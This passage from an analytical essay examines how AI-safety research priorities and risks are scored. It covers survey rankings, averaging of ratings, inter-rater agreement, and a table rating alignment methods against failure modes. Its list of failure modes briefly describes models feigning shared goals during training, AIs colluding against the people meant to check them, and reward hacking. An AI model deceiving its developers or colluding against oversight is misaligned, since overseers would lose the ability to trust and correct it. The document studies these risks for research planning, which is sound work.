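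The importance statement was that solving the area's core challenges, and using the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning over 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each and multiplied the two means to get a "promise" score out of 25. These were the top six:

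| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
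| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The broad pattern is plausible, with practical testing and monitoring near the top and the mathematical theory of deep learning near the bottom. The exact order is much less reliable, because only three people rated the importance of the top area. All three strongly agreed that it was important. If one of them had only agreed, the area would have scored 19.83 and come third. If that person had been neutral, it would have come sixth.

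Six of the top ten areas had only three or four importance ratings. An average of a few ratings is more likely to be extreme than an average of many, so areas with few ratings tend to fill both ends of a ranking. Here the top two areas and the bottom three each had three importance ratings, while the area with the most ratings, 16, came sixth. The top areas may still be worth funding, but a funder shouldn't give much weight to the gap between first place and sixth.

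Because respondents chose their own categories, different people rated different areas. If the few people who rated one category were generous or liked their own field, every area in it would score higher. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check for this because the survey was anonymous.

The means also hide disagreement. The sharpest disagreement was over the tractability of building AI architectures that researchers can formally verify, which twelve people rated. Their answers, which can be worked out from the published mean (3.33) and variance (2.97), were five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. Hardly anyone held the mildly optimistic view that the mean suggests. Five people thought $10 million would clearly help, and three were sure it wouldn't. A funder would learn more by asking those eight people why they disagree than by looking at the average.

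Even with a large sample, the scale would measure agreement that an area would "significantly" reduce risk, not the size of the reduction. Someone who is certain that one area would cut the risk by a tenth might strongly agree. The same person might think another area has an even chance of removing the risk completely, and answer "neutral". The second area would then get the lower rating even though its expected benefit is five times as large.

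Multiplying is still the right idea in principle, since money does little good in an area unless the area is both important and possible to make progress on. Suppose experts thought that solving an area would remove 20% of the risk, and that $10 million would get researchers 5% of the way there. If the benefit grows in proportion to progress, the $10 million would remove 1% of the risk, which a funder could compare with the cost. Multiplying "agree" (4) by "strongly agree" (5) gives 20, but that number doesn't measure an amount of risk, so a funder can't compare it with the cost.

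Multiplying ratings can also give a low rank to areas that suit a different funder. Access control for model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, which put it 44th. A government with $200 million to spend might rank it near the top. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list such areas separately as long-term opportunities.

Their list of the fifteen most promising areas has a smaller error. They say they kept only areas with a mean of at least 4 on both questions, but the list is actually the top fifteen areas by promise score. Two of them miss the cut-off for tractability. Research on safety in interactions between several AI agents scored 3.86, and research on how language models reason scored 3.50. The list also omits two areas that meet both cut-offs, one on transparency between agents and one on aligning AI with a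 plurality of values.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of the other limits. They got fewer responses than they had hoped for, call the results "directional" and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. They left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them on one of the questions. These include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research. An area's absence from the ranking therefore doesn't show that it is unpromising.

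### When averages work well enough

Many researchers average Likert ratings anyway, and they have a decent defence. Labovitz's *The Assignment of Numbers to Rank Order Categories* (1970) compared different ways of numbering ordered classes, including 18 generated randomly by computer, all of which preserved the order. Scores under different numberings correlated so closely that he called the error negligible. On this view, the relabelling test is too strict, because a result fails if even one bizarre set of labels would overturn it.

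According to *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), earlier researchers had shown that changing the numbers assigned to answers on a Likert scale can reverse virtually any finding. But they had not shown how easily this happens, or whether the numbers required resemble the way people use the scale. There is little reason to worry about a ranking that flips only when "strongly agree" counts for a hundred times as much as "agree".

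By this standard, the survey of research areas holds up better than one might expect. O'Brien and colleagues numbered the answers 1 to 5, but 0 to 4 would be just as natural. With those labels, every mean would fall by one and every product would change, but the first eleven areas would keep their places. The area on how language models reason would move. Its scores are uneven, with 5.00 for importance and 3.50 for tractability. It ties for 12th on the published scores, falls to 14th with labels from 0 to 4, and rises to joint ninth if the two means are added instead of multiplied.

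At the top of this list, the small number of raters is a bigger problem than the multiplication. Multiplying and adding give nearly the same ranking there, partly because the leading areas scored well on both questions, so their ratings fall within a narrow band. The choice can matter more for NVIDIA's hazard score, which multiplies factors that can each vary by a factor of four.

The defence applies to the order of the areas, not to the size of the differences between them. The top area has 4.6 times the promise of the last one on the published scores, but 9.75 times if the labels run from 0 to 4, so neither ratio can show how to divide a budget.

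High correlations are also less reassuring to a funder than to a sociologist, because two ways of scoring 76 areas can correlate almost perfectly and still disagree about the top three, and a funder may only have money for three. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on statistical models for ordinal data, warn that treating ordered answers as ordinary numbers can produce false positives, miss real differences and even reverse the apparent difference between two groups. They recommend models that estimate the spacing between the classes from the data instead of assuming equal steps, but such models need more than three answers per item to be of much use.

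Comparing the shares of raters who put each item in a given class or a higher one shows whether the order of two items' mean ratings depends on the labels. If one item's share is never lower than the other's for any class, its mean cannot be lower under any labels that keep the classes in order. If each item has the larger share for at least one class, some labels that keep the classes in order will reverse the order of the means.

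Two areas from the survey show both cases. Their published means and variances are again enough to recover the individual ratings.

| Share of raters | Hidden abilities, importance | Evaluation methods, importance | Hidden abilities, tractability | Evaluation methods, tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 44% | 29% | 25% | 33% |
| Agree or strongly agree | 94% | 86% | 100% | 87% |
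| Neutral or higher | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On importance, detecting hidden abilities leads on the first two rows and ties on the third, so it rates higher than evaluation methods whatever numbers are assigned to the labels. On tractability, hidden abilities has the higher mean, 4.25 to 4.20, but if "strongly agree" counts as 6, evaluation methods leads by 4.53 to 4.50. This suggests that the experts saw the two areas as about equally tractable. The check takes a few minutes, and anyone who publishes average ratings could make it possible by also publishing the counts.

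The best evidence for simple scores comes from fields where researchers can check them against results. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* describes work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which adding up a few weighted factors predicted clinical outcomes better than clinicians' intuition. People are good at spotting which factors matter and worse at combining them, so even a crude formula can help. But those formulas used real observations, and researchers tested their predictions against patients' outcomes.

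AI safety researchers can't check ratings of catastrophic risk against outcomes, but they can check some of their research scores. A tractability score is a prediction about whether $10 million will bring measurable progress within two years. A funder who puts that sum into each of several areas could write down beforehand what would count as progress, then see whether the areas with high scores made more of it. A tractability score of 4.25 records what a few experts believed in early 2025, and until someone runs this test, nobody knows how well such beliefs predict results.

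## Do different people give the same risk the same rating?

If one assessor calls a risk yellow and another calls it red, a company's release decision depends on which one it asked. Inter-rater agreement is how consistently independent assessors rate the same item. Researchers have measured it for climate forecasts, leisure hazards and software flaws, and more recently for a few kinds of AI rating.

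### Measuring agreement

Suppose two assessors independently rate the same 100 AI risks, with these results:

| | Second assessor: green | Second assessor: yellow | Second assessor: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: green | 40 | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| First assessor: yellow | 8 | 18 | 4 | 30 |
| First assessor: red | 2 | 3 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 73 risks (40 + 18 + 15), but some of that is luck. Both assessors call 50% of the risks green, 30% yellow and 20% red. Two people who handed out colours at random in those proportions would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 38% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

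kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.73 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Plain kappa counts a green-red disagreement the same as a green-yellow one. Quadratic weighting counts the green-red disagreement four times as heavily, which raises kappa for the same table to 0.70. A published kappa therefore means little unless the researchers say how they weighted it. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it can be used with more than two raters. By common convention, a kappa above about 0.6 is "substantial". Krippendorff advised against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67.

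Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every item gets the same rating. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), raters agreed 95.57% of the time on whether a chatbot had referred explicitly to a relationship with its user, yet alpha was only 0.101. In an invented example of how this can happen, two assessors each rate 95 of 100 risks green and 5 red, and they agree on 92 of them. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is 0.16. The risks that matter most in screening for rare catastrophes are the nine that at least one assessor rated red, and both assessors rated only one of those nine red.

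### Probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, gives its probability words official numerical meanings. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They paid 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences taken or adapted from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability its authors meant. One group saw only the sentences. A second could open the official table of meanings at any time. A third saw the official numerical range printed beside each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

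| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence didn't include a numerical range, the median reader gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same probability. A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%. The table of official meanings helped only a little. Participants also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each word could mean. That whole range fit the official meaning in 6% of cases without the table and 14% with it. Printing the range in the sentence worked better, but 41% of best estimates were still outside the official meaning, down from 53%.

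Budescu, Por and colleagues found the same pattern outside Illinois when they repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). Everywhere, laypeople read the statements as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and printing the numerical ranges brought their readings closer to the official meanings.

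A risk matrix can depart much further from the ordinary meanings of these words than the IPCC does. The pathogen matrix uses "unlikely" for anything under 1%, whereas the median reader in Illinois took the word to mean between 24% and 33%. One remedy is to fit the definitions to ordinary usage. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes cut-offs derived from how Americans use four of the terms. When researchers tried these cut-offs on Australian and British answers, about 40% of the answers fit, compared with 26% for the official cut-offs. But this remedy would not help much with catastrophic risks, for which assessors need numbers because ordinary English has no common word that separates 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

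### Familiar hazards and software flaws

People disagree even about familiar hazards. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced this variation to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom state.

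Computer security is a harder test of the method because the raters are professionals and the rules are detailed. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. An evaluator picks a value for each of eight metrics, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, and a formula turns these values into a score. The score falls into a band from "none" to "critical". Organisations use the result to decide how quickly to fix the flaw.

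For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users. The users disagreed on three of the metrics even for the two weaknesses at the top of a 2022 list of the most dangerous ones. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings from before. That figure counts people, so the share of individual ratings that changed may be much lower.

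Inconsistency depended more on the metrics than on the evaluators' experience, although 30% of the evaluators had never read the documentation. Wunder and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Holm and Afridi, in which 38% of evaluations put a flaw in a different severity band from the official US database. In the 2023 survey, 85% of users found CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. A rough score can still be useful if it is enough to get a bad flaw looked at.

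People can also draw different conclusions from a matrix that someone else has filled in. Sutherland and colleagues modelled their matrices on the UK's National Risk Register, a public list of threats to the country. Each likelihood class in the Register stands for chances five times as high as the class below. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 1,426 people to see imaginary flood risks on one of three matrix designs or in a short text. People with the standard matrix averaged 6.8 out of 8 on questions that mostly asked them to read off a risk's position, but they got fewer than half of the risk comparisons right.

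In the second experiment, which had 1,273 participants, labels that showed how fast the classes grew raised the average comparison score from 7.6 to 10.4 out of 18. The scores also became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from 3.6 to 4.3. Evidently only some readers made good use of the new labels. These experiments tested comprehension rather than agreement between raters, but board members who read the same matrix differently will still disagree about the risk.

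### What studies of AI ratings have found

Direct evidence on AI is thin. A handful of studies from 2025 and 2026 had several people independently rate the same items and published the agreement, but most of them rated something easier than the risk of a catastrophe:

- *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) had volunteers grade reports that evaluate AI models.
- *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) covered security threats to a payment protocol for AI agents. Its raters used a rubric called AIVSS, after practising on two examples.
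- *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) compared two assessors' scores for the strength of security controls.
- *Beyond Training* (2026) had two people rate the feasibility of measures for governing AI models while they run.
- *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) comes closest to a risk matrix, because its experts rated the likelihood and severity of harm from AI responses about mental health.

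| Study | Raters | Exact agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | 16, in varying pairs | 85% of 390 pairs | Alpha 0.75 and 0.83 for two kinds of report |
| *Beyond the Mandate* | 8 | 92% | Alpha 0.80 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.98) |
| *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* | 2 | 60% of 30 | Kappa 0.73, quadratic weights |
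| *Beyond Training* | 2 | 5 of 7 | Kappa 0.74, quadratic weights |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | 3 | – | Alpha −0.014 for likelihood, −0.001 for severity |

Three experts agreed no better than chance on the two quantities that define a risk matrix. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes responses, and their disagreement was systematic because they worked from different clinical frameworks. As expected, raters in other studies agreed much more when they could check their answers against a document or protocol. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differ so much in their raters, rubrics and subjects.

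Some of the better results are also weaker than they look. The two assessors of security controls were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time, but on a four-level scale, two people picking at random, with each level equally likely, would be that close 62.5% of the time. The kappa of 0.74 in *Beyond Training* falls to 0.53 without weighting, and changing a single rating would move it by about 0.13.

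The largest relevant study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked experts about AI risks as a whole. It used the Delphi method, in which experts could see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

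The experts rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, were to each risk, and they agreed most at the top of the scale. They reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable".

Part of that gap may come from how the paper defines consensus. It uses several definitions, all of which require 90% of answers to be within one point of the median. This is harder to meet when the median is 5, the top of the scale, because only two ratings qualify, compared with three in the middle. But two of the definitions also require more than 50% or 60% of answers to equal the median. This is much easier to meet at the top, because a median of 5 already means that at least half of the experts answered 5.

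Each expert rated severity by spreading 100 percentage points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The average ratings were almost identical, with the five most severe risks all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, but the experts differed sharply over how much probability to give the catastrophic level. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as misalignment (AI acting against human goals), than about some with real precedents, such as cybercrime. This disagreement over the catastrophic level is discouraging for anyone choosing a safety portfolio, since most of the expected loss lies there.

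Saeri and colleagues report averaged distributions for severity instead of applying a consensus rule. But they have published their data, so someone could calculate how often two experts would have put the same risk in the same class, which would be useful and take little work.

### Why assessors disagree

The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Differences over what words mean are the easiest to fix. In the Illinois experiment, each reader gave a word much the same meaning from one sentence to the next, but the meanings varied widely between readers. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences. People seem to have their own consistent meanings for these words, so replacing the words with numbers removes this source of disagreement.

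Using numbers doesn't help if the assessors are picturing different events. One participant in a preliminary survey of CVSS users complained that it was unclear which data a flaw would expose. In the Delphi study, "weapons and cyberattacks" covered both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing a commercial tool. The experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and companies would take "pragmatic" measures, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. Describing each risk more narrowly would reduce this kind of disagreement but make the list longer.

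Assessors may also have seen different evidence or weighed the same evidence differently. One may know of unpublished tests in which a model failed at laboratory work, while another has seen only the developer's summary. Sharing the evidence can resolve this, but it helps less with unprecedented events, which have no record to share. Experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey of research areas may have had this kind of disagreement when they split over whether $10 million would help to build formally verifiable AI.

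People also rate risks differently because they hold different values, and no amount of evidence will settle those disagreements. In the Delphi study's severity scale, the catastrophic level included more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion and "authoritarian lock-in", so someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is worse than a million deaths cannot express that in a rating. Sutherland and colleagues asked people whether a city should reduce the likelihood of a flood or its impact, when both options cost the same. Their published average implies that people chose impact about 55% of the time. Some were probably guessing, but differences in what people cared about could also produce a near-even split.

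Assessors tend to choose ratings near the middle of the scale, which makes their judgements look more alike than they are. According to *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard found that 75% of answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4, though accounts of the finding vary. If people did answer that way and spread their other answers evenly over 1, 2 and 5, two people choosing at random with those frequencies would be within one point of each other 72% of the time, compared with 52% if they used the whole scale evenly. A cautious assessor who avoids the extremes therefore agrees with colleagues more often without knowing any more about the risk.

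Finally, some disagreement comes from individual raters being inconsistent, as with the security professionals who changed their ratings after nine months. Asking the same person to rate the same risk twice is an easy way to measure this.

### Anchored definitions and discussion

For some tasks, defenders of matrices can rightly reply that clear definitions and some discussion would remove much of this scatter. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists used one written rubric to grade the suicide risk expressed in 20 online posts. Working independently, they reached weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96 and were never more than one level apart. The sample is small, and classifying written posts is easier than judging what harm an AI's answer might cause. But the result shows that experts can apply an ordered scale consistently even in a subject that requires a lot of judgement.

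Definitions help most when they point to something the rater can observe. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used AI models as judges of medical answers. The judges' agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.53 to 0.71 on four categories tied to explicit wording, such as whether an answer states a dose. It was only 0.31 and 0.19 on two categories that needed clinical judgement. These figures may not carry over to human raters, but they suggest that a team could be tempted to improve agreement by replacing a hard question ("is this answer dangerously overconfident?") with an easy one ("does it mention a dose?"), even though the easy one may have little to do with the risk.

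Gaps between anchors can also lead to different ratings. The Delphi team first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion of losses, then raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level, and two careful experts could reasonably have rated it differently.

The evidence on whether discussion brings ratings closer together is mixed. Ball and Watt's assessors still gave very different ratings after long reflection, and Saeri and colleagues concluded that their three rounds exposed disagreements without resolving them. More structured protocols may work better. Even so, defining "catastrophic" as more than 10,000 deaths does not help raters judge whether the chance of a pathogen attack is 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000.

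### Why agreement is not accuracy

Disagreement limits how accurate assessors can be. If each risk has one correct colour, at least one assessor is wrong whenever two choose different colours. The pair who disagreed on 27 of 100 risks must therefore have made at least 27 mistakes between them. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because they could both be wrong about all 73 risks on which they agreed.

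Raters can agree closely because they all follow the same rule. In *Beyond the Mandate*, raters matched the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, but one person had set those bands. This shows that other people can apply the rubric as that person did, not that threats in the top band are really the most dangerous. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* gives ambiguous cases the lower of the possible scores after adjudication. This is a sensible precaution when the score measures the strength of a safeguard, but it produces a single agreed score whether or not that score is right.

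People with similar training can share an error too. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts specialize in AI risk but have no track record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Even if the members of each group agreed closely with one another, at least one group would be badly wrong.

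A company that judges its panels by how well their members agree can end up trusting the less accurate panel. Suppose the pathogen attack that would kill 20,000 people has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, which makes it yellow. On one panel, five experts who have all read the same alarming paper each estimate 1 in 50, so all five rate the risk red. On another panel, five experts work separately and estimate 1 in 100, 1 in 500, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100 and one of them rates the risk red, but their median is exactly right.

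## What do tables of alignment methods against failure modes show?

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) rates seven alignment methods against seven failure modes in a table. Dung and Mai wanted to see how far the methods fail under the same conditions, since defence-in-depth adds little protection if they all do. Dung, a philosopher, told the online magazine Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence-in-depth means for AI.

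### The methods and the failure modes

The rows of the table are seven ways of making a model safe through its training or design:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards answers they would rate highly. Many developers already use this.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF): another AI does the rating, guided by a list of principles that people wrote.
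- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform the supervisor's imperfect labels.
- Debate: two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that go with concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
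- Scientist AI: developers train a model to predict and explain, not to pursue goals. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user enters a statement, such as that it will rain in Montreal on a certain day, and gets back the probability that it is true.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs. Developers then train a new AI to match what the person and the AIs achieved together, and repeat the cycle.

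The columns are conditions under which a method might fail:

- Cost: the method costs so much, mainly in lost performance, that developers won't or can't use it.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in training, models start pretending to share their developers' goals.
- Collusion: AIs that should check one another work together against people.
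- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- Judging: checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: a model behaves well in training, but what it learned leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

Dung and Mai used ticks, crosses and question marks. Here "yes" means that the method suffers from the failure mode.

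| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
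| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The 49 cells contain 27 yeses, 19 noes and three marked unclear. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation is risky because these methods are cheap but share almost all their failure modes. They call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising because these have the fewest failure modes. Since private companies are unlikely to accept the cost of either, Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue them. They also want more research on generalisation, which is a problem for six of the seven methods, and on combining debate with representation engineering, since the two have mostly different failure modes.

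### Where the text and the table disagree

Dung and Mai explain their marks in the text, but three of the 49 marks don't match the explanations.

Two of them concern iterated amplification. Dung and Mai write that AIs trained this way could still reach superhuman ability, and so may be prone to deception and to collusion when working on separate parts of a task, but the table has "no" in both cells. The third concerns Scientist AI. Dung and Mai argue that goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that even a chatbot without goals could manipulate people or help someone misuse it. They conclude that capability is a failure mode, but the table has "unclear".

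Dung and Mai's discussion of the results doesn't make clear which version they meant. In one passage they exempt only debate and Scientist AI from the problem of early deception, which fits what they wrote about iterated amplification. In another they group iterated amplification with Scientist AI as costly methods that avoid the failure modes of the cheap ones, including deception. Their October 2025 preprint has the same table, so the mismatches were already there before the July 2026 conference version.

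If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of the two in the printed table, and Scientist AI has two instead of one. Representation engineering still has two. Iterated amplification would then no longer be among the methods with the fewest failure modes. Even in the printed table, it ties with representation engineering, which Dung and Mai don't include among those methods.

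A more generous reader could take "may be prone" to mean "unclear". Iterated amplification would then have two definite failure modes and two uncertain ones, so it could at best tie with representation engineering.

The correction also changes how representation engineering compares with iterated amplification, even without counting failure modes. In the printed table, representation engineering fails under early deception and iterated amplification fails on cost, so the choice depends on which problem matters more. In the table corrected to match the text, iterated amplification has both of representation engineering's failure modes, plus cost and collusion. Iterated amplification then can't rank ahead under any weighting of the columns, provided that a "yes" is equally serious for both methods.

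Dung and Mai are also inconsistent about representation engineering. In their method-by-method review, they call generalisation a key failure mode for it, and the table matches. But their discussion lists generalisation among the problems it avoids. They also call its cost low in one place and moderate in another.

Three mismatches in 49 cells is not many for a first attempt. Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", present it as a proof of concept and ask for more mature, evidence-backed versions before anyone uses such tables to direct research. Their warning about RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation also still holds, because none of the mismatches involves these methods, which have identical marks in every column except collusion. The ranking at the top of the table, which a funder might be tempted to act on, is much more fragile.

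### What counting the marks assumes

Counting the yeses in each row shows which methods have the fewest failure modes. The count measures risk only if every "yes" stands for roughly the same chance of failure. That chance depends on how likely the condition is to arise and how likely the method is to fail if it does.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that models become deceptive early in training, and a 90% chance that representation engineering fails if they do. The "yes" for that pair stands for a 45% chance of failure. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that AIs collude, and a 10% chance that iterated amplification fails if they do. The "yes" for that pair stands for a 0.5% chance. With these invented numbers, the first failure is 90 times as likely as the second, but each "yes" adds one to the total.

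Dung and Mai's definition of a failure mode requires only a "non-negligible" chance of failure, so a "yes" in their table can cover very different levels of risk. The top class of a risk matrix has the same range compression. Dung and Mai do distinguish degrees of concern in the text, where collusion is a "clear" failure mode for debate but only a "possible" one for weak-to-strong generalisation, but the table marks both as "yes".

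The standard for a "no" also varies. Dung and Mai mark debate "no" for deception because formal results show that honest strategies can win, so a successful debate can expose a deceptive model. Those results hold under idealised assumptions. They mark weak-to-strong generalisation "yes", even though they write that a sufficiently good feedback process may prevent deception. Both arguments assume that the method works well. There may be good reasons to trust debate more, but a stricter rater could reasonably have marked both cells "unclear".

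Adding up a row also gives every column equal weight, even though the cost column differs in kind from the others. A "yes" for cost means that developers may not use the method, while a "yes" for collusion means that it may not work if they do. A government willing to accept the cost can ignore that column. Going by the text, Scientist AI would then have one failure mode and one unclear cell, compared with two failure modes for representation engineering and three for iterated amplification. For a company that won't accept weaker models, cost alone might rule out Scientist AI.

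Finally, the columns can overlap, so counting yeses can count one weakness twice. Dung and Mai give RLHF a "yes" for capability because people can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own skills. They give it another for judging because the method fails if people don't find work easier to assess than to do. These are nearly the same weakness. Both of representation engineering's yeses are about deception. A deceptive model might trick the technique, and the technique might train a model to deceive better.

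The next table shows how the totals change if the capability column is merged with judging, and deception with generalisation. A merged column gets a "yes" if either original column had one.

| Method | Yeses as printed | Yeses following the text | Following the text, with columns merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | 1, plus 2 unclear | 2, plus 1 unclear | 2, plus 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 2 | 1 |
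| Iterated amplification | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| RLHF | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Debate | 5, plus 1 unclear | 5, plus 1 unclear | 4, plus 1 unclear |
| RLAIF | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Weak-to-strong | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Merging columns moves iterated amplification from near the top of the ranking to level with RLHF, the method it was meant to improve on. It also removes debate's only "no", which some people would consider the most important thing about debate. Merging the columns and keeping them apart are both judgement calls, and the ranking depends on which is chosen.

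A reader of Foom's article raised a deeper objection to treating the columns as separate. An intelligent adversary could deliberately cause several failures at once, even ones that would not normally occur together. For example, a deceptive model might wait until it could collude with others.

The row totals also leave out some of each method's weaknesses. Dung and Mai separate general failure modes, which many methods could share, from specific ones, which affect a narrow family of methods, and their table has columns only for the general ones. It therefore omits that debate depends on truths being easier to argue for than falsehoods, and that representation engineering might fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable pattern in the model's internal activity. Leaving these out is sensible in a study of shared failures, but it makes the totals unsuitable for ranking the methods.

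The table also doesn't record how much a method helps when it works, and a method with few failure modes can easily have only a small benefit. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes the steering of internal activity, a central part of representation engineering, as a way to "slightly encourage the model to be nice" and add another layer of defence.

### New evidence and old marks

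Research published since the preprint is relevant to several cells, and it shows that a "yes" or "no" can record little of what people learn.

Dung and Mai marked the cost of debate "unclear", partly because human judges are expensive and AI judges might be able to replace them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate made human judges more accurate, but its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant improvements in accuracy to declines. Weaker AI judges therefore look like a less promising way to reduce the cost, but stronger ones might do better, so "unclear" is probably still the right mark.

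The "no" for debate and deception is also still largely theoretical. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives evidence that debate can help with a related problem, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its trainers score it. But the researchers leave the link between debate and reduced deception and scheming to future work.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for Scientist AI in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about how training behaves and how rare such predictors are. This bears on one of Dung and Mai's reasons for worrying about capability, that goals might emerge in a powerful enough system. It doesn't answer their other reason, because the proof excludes deliberate misuse, as well as honest mistakes caused by too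 little data or computing power. The paper also doesn't show that the method is affordable, because it sets requirements for preparing the training data but has no finished procedure for doing so. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and be much less worried about Scientist AI, but still have no reason to change any marks in the table.

Measured results avoid this problem where they are available. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and stating known falsehoods under pressure. They scored each method on several tests by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

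share closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

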